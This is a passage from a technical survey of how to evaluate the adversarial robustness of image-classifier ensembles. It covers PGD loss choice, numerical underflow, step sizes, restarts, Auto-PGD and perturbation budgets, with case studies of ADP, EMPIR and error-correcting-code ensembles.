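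Very few of those models were ensembles, and DLR did worst on one of them. That ensemble had three members trained with the diversity method of Pang and colleagues, and its reported accuracy at ε = 0.02 was 34.0%. Under PGD with steps of ε/4, its accuracy was 6.0% with cross-entropy, 6.1% with the margin loss and 13.3% with DLR. This may be because the diversity training changes the scores of the wrong classes, and DLR divides by a quantity that depends on one of those scores. An evaluator who can run only two losses on an ensemble should probably not replace the margin loss with DLR.

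### Rounding and underflow

Rounding and underflow can both corrupt the cross-entropy gradient. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens once the margin passes roughly 17. The coefficient $p_y-1$ is then zero but the tiny $p_c$ are not, so the attack still raises the wrong classes' scores but no longer lowers the true class's. At a margin of around 100, the $p_c$ underflow, meaning they are too small to store and also become zero, and the whole gradient is lost.

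An ensemble can easily reach margins large enough to make the cross-entropy gradient zero if the code sums its members' logits instead of averaging them. Both methods predict the same label. But if sixteen members each have a margin of 7, summing gives a margin of 112 and a gradient of zero, while averaging keeps the margin at 7 and the gradient usable.

This may explain an odd result in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023). They attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 ensembles that sum their members' probabilities, at ε = 0.031. Plain PGD reduced robust accuracy to 0.5% with six members and 0.4% with sixteen, so the softmax was not preventing the attack from working. When they removed the softmax to get a better gradient but kept the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy rose to 21.8% and 61.3%. When they also replaced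 cross-entropy with the margin loss, it fell to 0.0% for both. Removing a step that might mask the gradient can therefore make an attack much weaker if the loss does not suit the new outputs.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, work out how to scale the logits to minimize the effect of these errors. They multiply all the logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits and is treated as a constant when they compute the gradient. The useful part of the gradient, which closes the gap between the top two classes, has the coefficient c(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper limit, about 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the relative error is smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. They recompute the best t at every step.

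For two classes the coefficient is $t/\big(\Delta(1+e^{t})\big)$, which peaks at t ≈ 1.28 whatever the gap. An older version of the loss fixed t at 1, where the coefficient is only 3 or 4% below its peak. As this small difference would suggest, the new loss hardly improves on the old one. On 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points more.

The gain over plain cross-entropy was 39 points on the classifier that Croce and Hein had found and 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other 14. The paper attributes these gains to more accurate arithmetic. That explanation is doubtful for the small gains, because adversarially trained classifiers are seldom confident enough to cause underflow, and with more than two classes, scaling the logits also changes how the loss weights the wrong classes relative to each other. Running the same attack in 64-bit arithmetic would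 separate the two effects, because it reduces rounding error without changing the loss.

When the gradient is sound, it matters little which good attack is used. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one strong attack with 17 attacks combined on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, and the difference was under one point. If changing the loss moves an ensemble's score by 10 or 20 points, the gradient is faulty under at least one of the losses, and the lower score may also overstate the ensemble's robustness.

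### Imbalanced gradients

Even an exactly computed gradient can mislead an attack. The margin loss is the sum of two terms, the highest score among the wrong classes and the negative of the true class's score. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where the gradients of these terms point in opposite directions and the larger one leads the attack the wrong way.

Suppose an image has a single pixel value and, near the starting point, increasing it lowers the true class's score by 3 per unit and the wrong class's score by 2. The margin loss rises by 1 per unit, so PGD increases the value. If the true class's score soon levels off, the attack gets stuck with the label still correct. Decreasing the value would have raised both scores, but the wrong class's score would have kept climbing and eventually overtaken the true class's. An attack that tried only to raise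 the wrong class's score would have decreased the value and succeeded.

They found this in real classifiers by running 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For ordinary adversarial training, the full margin loss beat either of its terms alone, as expected. For four variants of adversarial training, raising the highest wrong score alone fooled more images than the full margin loss. Croce and Hein had tested networks trained by the same four methods with their attack suite, AutoAttack, and measured accuracies 23 to 40 points below those reported.

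Ma and colleagues address this by splitting the run in two. The attack first follows one of the two terms, switching between them at each restart, and then follows the full margin loss. On 6 of 17 defences, this lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best single attack they tried. They name label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards slightly softened labels, as a major cause of the problem, and warn that the usual tests for gradient masking don't detect it. They tested only single classifiers. An ensemble that averages logits has two such terms for every member, so there are more ways for one term to dominate.

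### Losses that measure the wrong thing

A loss is consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats an inconsistent loss as a more fundamental problem than a poor gradient, because an attack can fully maximize such a loss within the perturbation budget and still fail.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy is inconsistent because it can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. If the true class has a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55, the prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.80. If the true class has 0.40 and nine wrong classes share the rest equally, the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. The margin loss, applied to the ensemble's combined scores, does not have this problem.

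A consistent loss is harder to find when the members vote. Suppose three members classify images into two classes. On one image they give the true class probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90, so the vote is wrong although the average is 0.63. On a second they give it 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, so the vote is right although the average is 0.37. An attack that minimises the average probability would choose the second image, even though only the first fools the ensemble. For two classes and an odd number of members, minimising the median margin would be consistent, because the vote is wrong exactly when the median is below zero. But the median takes its gradient from one member at a time, which can make the search harder.

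### EMPIR

An inconsistent loss can still be good enough for an attack. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) built ensembles from networks of different numerical precision. Low-precision networks store their weights and activations in a few bits, and earlier work had found them harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, the ensemble took a majority vote of one ordinary 32-bit network and two low-precision ones.

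The ensemble's reported robust accuracy was 13.5% at ε = 0.1 under 40 steps of PGD. A single 32-bit network scored 10.7% under the same attack, so the gain was already below three points. The paper's headline gain of 15.2 points is an average over four attacks, three of which reduced the ensemble's accuracy less than PGD did.

Sen and colleagues also used a questionable gradient, averaged only over the members that had voted for the ensemble's final label. Once the attack fools one member of three, that member no longer contributes to the gradient, so later steps may return it to the correct label. They also chose voting for ensembles of three or more because it scored better under attack than averaging probabilities. Choosing a design by its score under a weak attack can favour the one whose gradient is least useful to the attacker.

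Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple attack that averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. Rounding to a few bits has a zero gradient, just as voting does, but EMPIR's code included a workaround that rounds in the forward pass and uses an approximate gradient in the backward pass. At ε = 0.031, robust accuracy fell to 1.5%. Because robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, it is also at most 1.5% at ε = 0.1, a ninth of the reported figure.

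The attack on EMPIR used a loss based on the members' average probabilities, which the attackers knew was inconsistent with a majority vote. It still worked because the average and the vote disagree only when the true class's average probability is in a middle range. With three members and two classes, an average below 1/6 means that every member gives the true class less than one half, so it gets no votes. With ten classes, an average below 1/30 is enough to guarantee this. EMPIR's members were weak enough for the attack to push the average below the middle range on almost every image. The mismatch could matter much more against members that are harder to fool.

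### Error-correcting codes

In an error-correcting-code ensemble, each member is trained on a different yes-or-no classification of the image. Every class has a codeword, a string of bits, and each member predicts one bit of it. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the members' joint output. If any two codewords differ in at least d bits, the ensemble still returns the correct class when up to (d − 1)/2 members, rounded down, are wrong. Training members on different tasks is meant to give them different weaknesses.

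In 2019, Verma and Swami reported that an ensemble of this kind had 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can beat the 10% expected from guessing. They cited the fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence that the gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy should have fallen to 10% long before ε = 0.5.

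They found the cause in the code. Each member's output went through a sigmoid, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the cross-entropy added another logarithm. The sigmoid is flat when a member is confident, and the whole chain was numerically very unstable. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, and robust accuracy fell to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, made five attempts at each from different random starts, and counted an attempt as successful if it fooled the ensemble at any of its 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell to below 5%. So at least 37 of the 57 points of robust accuracy came from the broken gradient, and most of the rest came from an incomplete search.

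Philippon and Gagné replied that the idea had failed partly because of the architecture. In the 2019 ensemble, groups of four members shared most of their layers, so one change to the image could fool all four. With 16 members arranged this way, the most damaging of their PGD attacks reduced accuracy to 1.4% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy was 7.1% when pairs shared layers and 26.4% when all members were independent. Their ordinary ensembles were close to zero. Adversarial training of the independent members, each on its own adversarial examples, raised accuracy to about 44%.

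Their results also show that the loss can badly distort a comparison. The table covers the version in which four members share layers. The gap is the difference between the top two class scores when every member is confident and correct and the two classes' codewords are as close as the design allows.

| Members | Gap in class scores | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
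| 16 | 16 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 32 | 18.0% | 3.3% |
| 64 | 64 | 31.3% | 5.6% |

Longer codes seem to add 30 points of robustness when the attack uses cross-entropy, but almost all of that gain disappears when it uses the margin loss. This pattern fits the rounding problem, which starts at a gap of about 17.

The 26.4% for independent members is better supported than the original 57%. Accuracy fell to about zero by ε = 0.08, so these ensembles pass the check that the older one failed. But 26.4% is still only an upper bound, and probably a loose one. The estimate was 41.1% before the attack was changed to keep adversarial examples found partway through a run instead of always using the last image. All the attacks were also untargeted and gradient-based, whereas targeting nine classes with five starts each lowered the 2019 ensemble's accuracy from under 20% to under 5%.

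## Choosing the number of steps, the step size and the restarts

Apart from the budget, PGD has three settings: the step count T, the step size α and the number of random starts. Poor choices can make a fragile ensemble look robust. One well-known ensemble had 48% robust accuracy under its designers' settings, but other researchers lowered this to 0% at the same budget, mostly by changing the three settings.

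### How far the attack can travel

An attack with T steps of size α can move each pixel value by at most T × α. Ten steps of size ε/10 can therefore move it by at most ε, which is often too little after a random start.

Suppose that every step moves a given pixel value in the same direction. Its random starting point is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of the original value, so its distance from the edge it is heading for is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ε. The share of pixel values that cannot get to their edge is therefore

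$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{T\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With a reach of ε, half of the pixel values fall short of the edge. These stop, on average, halfway between the original value and the edge, so the average change over all pixel values is 0.75ε. If the ensemble were linear, the attack would do only as much damage as one that changed every pixel value by 0.75ε. Tripling α raises the reach to 3ε, so every pixel value can get to either edge.

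In practice, gradients change sign during an attack, so the net distance a pixel moves is smaller than the attack's reach (the number of steps times the step size). If a fifth of the steps go the wrong way, the net distance is 60% of the reach, and crossing the whole range from −ε to +ε takes a reach of about 3.3ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of ε/4, which gave a reach of 1.75ε for the seven steps they used in training and 5ε for the 20 steps in their hardest test. Naseem and colleagues' 2026 evaluation still used a reach of only ε, with ten steps of ε/10.

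### ADP: from 48% to 0%

Pang and colleagues call their diversity training adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers together, with an extra term in the objective that rewards disagreement about the wrong classes. For each member m, take its class probabilities, drop the true class and scale the rest to a vector $v_m$ of length one. If V is the matrix with these vectors as columns, the ensemble's diversity is

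$$D=\det(V^{\top}V),$$

the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when any two are identical. For two members it is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises

$$\sum_{m}-\log p_{m,y}\;-\;a\,H(\bar p)\;-\;b\,\log D ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. Pang and colleagues set a = 2 and b = 0.5.

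The diversity term doesn't work without the entropy term. D depends on how a member divides the leftover probability among the wrong classes, but not on how much is left over. Without the entropy term, the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 and leaves nothing to divide. With it, the formula for the ideal three-member ensemble gives the true class a probability of about 0.59, and each member splits the other 0.41 equally among three wrong classes of its own. If only one member gives "cat" any probability, a change that pushes that member towards "cat" should get little help from the other two.

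One study tested an ensemble with BIM, PGD and the momentum method, using ten steps of size ε/10 for each. At ε = 0.01, the ensemble's accuracy under PGD was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble of three normally trained members.

BIM reduced the ADP ensemble's accuracy to 46.6%, slightly lower than PGD did, although the two attacks differ only in where they start. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats this as a sign that the attacks had not converged. The pattern is clearer in Pang and colleagues' full results, where BIM was stronger than PGD in 13 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although PGD was stronger in all six on MNIST.

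Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε, which would explain both halves of that pattern. On colour photographs, a random start puts PGD at a disadvantage because half of the pixel values may end up short of the edge of the allowed range they are moving towards. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white. A black pixel can only get brighter, so its allowed range is ε wide instead of 2ε, and the ten steps can cross it from any start.

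Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training objective that would mask gradients, so they expected an ordinary attack to work with better settings. They started from the designers' evaluation code and trained weights. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.01 after each change.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
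| More than 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three repeats | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

The first change produced the largest drop, 22 points, with no extra computation, while the next 16 points took 25 times as much computation. Reach was already 3ε after the first change, so it can't explain those 16 points. The attack needed the extra steps to find the right combination of pixel changes, since the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others change.

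Croce and Hein attacked the ADP ensemble at ε = 0.02, where its reported accuracy was 30.4%. They kept the original step size of ε/10 but ran 100 steps from each of five random starts, and accuracy fell to 0.36%. The original attack had therefore used too few steps, and its small step size was not a problem in itself.

PGD starts close to the original image and moves outwards to find an image that the ensemble misclassifies. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which removed the last 7 points, instead starts from a distant image that is already misclassified. It then moves along the boundary between misclassified and correctly classified images towards the original, and succeeds if it gets within ε of it. To find starting images, Tramèr and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the actual limit. They then ran 20 steps of the Brendel–Bethge attack from each.

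PGD and the Brendel–Bethge attack also fail in different ways, so an image on which one fails may well be easy for the other. PGD fails when it gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the image is still classified correctly. The Brendel–Bethge attack works with misclassified images throughout, and fails when it gets stuck too far from the original.

### Why fixed steps stall or cycle

PGD can stop making progress when its steps are too large. Suppose that only one pixel value still matters and the budget is 8 grey levels. The ensemble makes a mistake only if that value changes by between +2.5 and +3.5, and the loss is highest at +3. Starting from 0 with steps of 2, the attack moves to 2, overshoots to 4, and then alternates between the two. More steps won't help, but halving the step size will, because a step of 1 from either point lands on 3. A new random start helps half the time,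 because the attack visits points that are 2 apart and the range that causes a mistake is 1 wide.

Real attacks also cycle. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that when an image has no adversarial example within the budget, the attack commonly alternates between two points on the boundary of the allowed region. The gradient points to a higher loss outside the region, so each step overshoots the boundary and the projection brings the image back. They also saw longer cycles, and those of four or more images were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images are larger. They saw no cycles in the interior of the region.

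Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, so if the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence of images for as long as it runs.

### Auto-PGD's schedule

Larger steps explore more of the allowed region but overshoot peaks in the loss, while smaller steps settle closer to a peak that may be low. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress slows, so the user sets only the number of steps.

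Its first step size is 2ε. A plain PGD step of that size would send every pixel value to one edge or the other, whatever its current position. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which gives it some momentum. It then reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a 100-step run, they fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The attack halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these is true:

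- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After Auto-PGD halves the step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/128.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at three fixed step sizes. The table shows accuracy under attacks that used the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five random starts. The perturbation budget was 0.02 for the two ensembles and 8/255 for the single classifiers.

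| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP ensemble | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| ADP ensemble with adversarial training | 7.3% | 6.0% | 17.2% | 3.5% |
| Single, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Single, with restricted hidden features | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Single, with "feature scattering" | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

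No fixed step size was best for every model. Steps of 2ε were the worst choice for both ensembles but the best for the last two single classifiers. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like those two distort the loss so badly that following it closely is useless, and that PGD with huge steps works against them as a partly informed random search. An evaluator who finds that 2ε works best should therefore suspect gradient masking.

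Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 models. Its average advantage was small, at 54.0% compared with 54.8% for the best single fixed setting, a step of ε/4 with momentum. Its main benefit is avoiding a bad fixed setting, which would have made the attack up to 14 points weaker on the ADP ensemble with adversarial training.

Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a longer run is not a continuation of a shorter one. With more steps, the attack explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. To plot accuracy against step count, an evaluator needs a separate run for each point.

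### Stopping when the attack repeats itself

Doldo and colleagues keep the fixed step size and use the cycles to save computation. After each step, their version of PGD checks the predicted label and stops if it is wrong. Otherwise it computes a hash of the current change to the image and compares it with the hashes of all earlier changes. If the hash matches an earlier one, the attack is in a cycle and cannot succeed from this start, so it stops and counts the image as correctly classified. The measured robust accuracy is the same as for a full run.

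They tested this on 12 models with up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 per image, starting from the original image. Eleven were single classifiers, and the twelfth, MixedNUTS, combines two. The number of steps fell by 90 to 92% on four of the five ImageNet models, including MixedNUTS, and by 42% on the fifth. On the three CIFAR-10 models, it fell by 46%, 95% and 96%. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 96% on two models but by less than 2% on the other two, because most of their surviving images had not started to cycle within 1,000 steps.

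Checking the label after each step also saves computation, because the attack can stop once the model misclassifies the image. When the attack succeeded, the median number of steps it needed was two or three on every model. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, runs all the steps even after the attack has succeeded.

The method suits ensembles because each step it saves avoids a pass through every member. It requires the same image to give the same gradient every time, so it doesn't work on a model that adds random noise to its inputs. It also doesn't work with attacks that use momentum, including Auto-PGD, because their next step also depends on earlier ones.

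Doldo and colleagues also dispute that Auto-PGD is stronger. They compared it with their own attack on seven CIFAR classifiers, none of them an ensemble. Their attack took a total of 500 steps per image and jumped to a new random start whenever it detected a cycle. It reduced accuracy further than Auto-PGD did on five of the seven classifiers, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of those.

Differences that large are hard to believe. Croce and Hein also tested one of the four classifiers, at the same budget and with about the same number of steps. In both papers, plain PGD left it with about 62% accuracy. For Auto-PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, though, Croce and Hein report 61.5%, while Doldo and colleagues report 69.4%. An 8-point difference for the same attack on the same model suggests a fault in Doldo and colleagues' newer comparison, perhaps in how they set up Auto-PGD. On the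 other two classifiers, Auto-PGD was stronger by 0.2 and 1.0 points.

Their criticism of the original comparison has more merit. When plain PGD divides a fixed number of steps among several starts, it wastes any steps it takes in cycles, and jumping to a new start would use them better. But in their own results, the jumps lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so this waste can't account for much of Auto-PGD's advantage. On strongly robust single classifiers, Auto-PGD and PGD with steps of ε/4 seem to perform about equally well. Auto-PGD did better on the two ADP ensembles, but two ensembles from one paper are weak evidence.

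### What more steps reveal

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) used CIFAR-10 to test ensembles that average their members' probabilities, with a budget of 8/255. Its version of PGD used the Adam update rule, which adjusts the step for each pixel value according to its recent gradients. The table shows how accuracy fell as the number of steps increased.

| Model | 5 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps |
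|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 29% | 9% | 4% |
| Two members | 52% | 38% | 2% |
| Single classifier, adversarial training | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| Two members, adversarial training | 56% | 52% | 52% |

After 20 steps, the ordinary two-member ensemble looked 29 points more robust than a single classifier, but after 500 steps the robustness of both was close to zero. The second member had slowed the attack without making it less likely to succeed in the end. Ensembles often take longer to attack, so a comparison at a small, fixed number of steps favours them.

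Adversarial training still made a difference after 500 attack steps. An ensemble trained on examples generated by attacking both members together had an accuracy of 52%, compared with 47% for two classifiers trained separately and then combined.

For their best model, a four-member ensemble with joint adversarial training, Grefenstette and colleagues kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling. Both the ensemble and its individual members levelled off after about 100 steps, the members at between 23.7% and 43.9% and the ensemble at 49.7%. The ensemble's accuracy was only 2 or 3 percentage points lower than at 20 steps, so the 20-step estimate had been roughly right. Averaging the same members' logits instead, which gives a more reliable gradient, produced an accuracy of 48.7%. The small difference suggests that the softmax was masking little of the ensemble's vulnerability.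 The researchers still could not rule out a stronger attack.

These results don't establish one step count that works for every ensemble. A hundred steps were enough for this ensemble, but the ADP ensemble needed 250 at a smaller perturbation budget. Doldo and colleagues cite 1,000 as the long-standing recommendation. Attacks built for ensembles can need far fewer steps, as Yu and colleagues report for MORA.

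### What restarts add

Mądry and colleagues' results for their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 show how restarts compare with extra steps.

| Steps | Random starts | Most steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 60 extra steps per image. Increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points but took 760 extra steps. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps was therefore much more effective per unit of computation, but adding restarts to the 100-step attack lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points.

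How much restarts help depends on why the attack fails. If each run succeeds on a vulnerable image with probability s, and the runs are independent, then all R runs fail with probability $(1-s)^R$. With s = 0.5, as in the example with one pixel value, five runs reduce the chance that all of them fail to about 3%.

On a real ensemble, s varies widely from image to image. The ADP ensemble classified about 93% of the test images correctly before the attack and about 10% after one run of PGD with 250 steps. All of that 10% were vulnerable, so a single run succeeded on roughly nine in ten vulnerable images. If every vulnerable image had had that same chance, three runs would have left about 0.1% of the test images correctly classified. They left 7%, because PGD failed on mostly the same images from every start. When restarts keep failing on the same images, the remaining computation is better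 used on a different kind of attack. In this case, the Brendel–Bethge attack fooled the ensemble on all the images that PGD had missed.

### A procedure

These results suggest setting the three values in this order.

1. Begin with steps of ε/4, T = 20 and one random start, which gives a reach of 5ε. Double T until two doublings in a row lower accuracy by less than about half a point. Small increases won't do, since an attack that is converging slowly can look finished if T only goes from 50 to 60.
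2. At that value of T, try a smaller and a larger step size, such as ε/10 and ε, and keep the reach at 4ε or more. Run Auto-PGD as well. If another step size wins clearly, go back to the first stage with it, since a smaller step usually needs a larger T.
3. Score each image by its worst result over all the runs so far, which costs nothing.
4. Spend the rest of the computation on new random starts for the images that survived. Stop when several starts in a row fool the ensemble on almost no new images.

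Restarts come last partly because they need to run only on the images that earlier runs failed to get misclassified. If 1,000 of 10,000 images remain, each further start takes at most a tenth of the compute of a full run. Repeating an attack that is too short also makes little sense. Every repeat of the original ten-step attack on the ADP ensemble could have moved an image by at most ε from its starting point.

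A flat curve of accuracy against T shows only that this attack, with this loss and step size, has stopped finding new adversarial examples. Once plain PGD is in a cycle on every surviving image, its curve stays flat whether or not those images have adversarial examples within the budget. The ADP ensemble's curve was flat at 10% beyond 250 steps, although its robust accuracy was zero. In Grefenstette and colleagues' tests, 500 sign-gradient steps reduced the ordinary two-member ensemble's accuracy to 13%, while the same number of Adam steps reduced it to 2%.

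In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a single CIFAR-10 classifier that has a random internal starting state. They ran PGD at 8/255 with five restarts and averaged each gradient over five random draws. Accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps, 77.9% after 20, 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100. Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and they interpreted the steady decline as a sign of informative gradients. They then ran PGD on a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on their own classifier. Its accuracy was 70.6%, more than 5 points lower than under the direct attack, even though the second attack used none of the classifier's gradients.

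## Choosing the perturbation budget

The budget ε limits how much PGD may change an image, and the step count, step size and restarts determine how well it searches within that limit. Researchers have tested ensembles with different values of ε.

### Where the usual budgets come from

Most evaluations use a few conventional budgets. Scionis and colleagues take these as the reference values, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

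| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The two ℓ2 budgets both allow a change of about two grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly across the image. The budgets themselves are very different in size because an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

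The ℓ∞ budgets are whole numbers of grey levels because image files store colours that way. Otherwise, researchers seem to choose them mostly out of habit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that researchers typically used 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST, but knew of no stated reasons for these choices. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 and 0.3 in 2017, and later researchers probably kept those values to make their results comparable.

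A sensible budget is too small to change what the picture shows. One guide is the distance between images of different classes. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest such ℓ∞ distance among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.27. The image halfway between those two is 0.135, or about 34 grey levels, from each, so no classifier can be robust on both at that budget. The conventional budget of 8 grey levels (8/255) is well below this. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.07, so the conflict starts at about 9 grey levels, just above the conventional budget.

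### How a small budget can flatter an ensemble

Combining classifiers can increase the change an attacker needs to make but still leave it small. In the earlier example with two pixel values, a change of just over 0.05 fools either member, and a change of just over 0.10 fools the ensemble. At a budget of 0.07, the ensemble is robust on that image and neither member is. At 0.12, the attacker can fool all three. Someone who tested only at 0.07 would correctly conclude that the ensemble is harder to fool, but wouldn't learn how small the gain is.

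Yu and colleagues tested four kinds of diversity-trained ensemble on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 usual for adversarially trained models. The most robust was an eight-member DVERGE ensemble that averaged logits, which kept 60.5% accuracy under the MORA attack. At ε = 0.02, most of the ensembles in the study had accuracy at or near 0%. On CIFAR-100, most fell to that level at ε = 0.01.

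They also tested an ensemble of eight adversarially trained DVERGE members at ε = 0.03, and its accuracy was 39.4%. A reader who overlooked the budgets would rank this ensemble 21 points below the other one, even though it was attacked with a budget three times as large.

A paper can legitimately test at 0.01 if it says so, since the result is then a claim about a weaker attacker. The DVERGE ensemble without adversarial training was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.7% compared with 86.7%, so it might be the better choice for someone who expects only tiny changes. But its 60.5% is not evidence that diversity training can replace adversarial training.

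### The robustness curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead of measuring it at one value. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. The robustness curve is then

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

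Suppose we know these distances, in grey levels, for two models on the same ten images:

- Model A: 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7
- Model B: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 9, 10, 11, 12

| Budget in grey levels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2.55 (ε = 0.01) | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 5 grey levels. Model A leads by 50 points at ε = 0.01 and trails by 40 at 8/255.

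Summarising each robustness curve in one number doesn't settle which model is better, because the ranking depends on which number is used. Model B is better by the area under the curve, which equals the average distance (4.8 for B and 4.2 for A), but model A is better by the median distance (4.5 for A and 2 for B).

Risse and colleagues found robustness curves that crossed among real CIFAR-10 classifiers, all small networks with two convolutional layers. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

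| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with wider margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255 but worse than all the other robust methods at 8/255. The accuracies were measured using PGD with a library's standard settings, so some are probably too high, and gaps of a point or two mean little. The 19-point gap at 8/255 between adversarial training and training on a provable bound is harder to explain by the attack settings.

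They also proved that testing at several budgets does not solve the problem in general. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they constructed data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. Real curves are unlikely to be that extreme, but authors have some freedom to choose budgets that suit their method. Of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at a single budget.

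### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta)\ne y .$$

One run gives an estimate of d(x) for each image, and sorting the estimates gives the whole curve. Each estimate is at least as large as the true distance, so the curve is again an upper bound.

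For a linear classifier with two classes, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient. In the two-pixel ensemble, that is 0.2/2 = 0.10. Neural networks are not linear, so an attack can use the formula only as a first guess. Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that starts from such a guess. The attack shrinks the allowed radius when it has found a misclassified image and expands it otherwise, making smaller adjustments as the run goes on.

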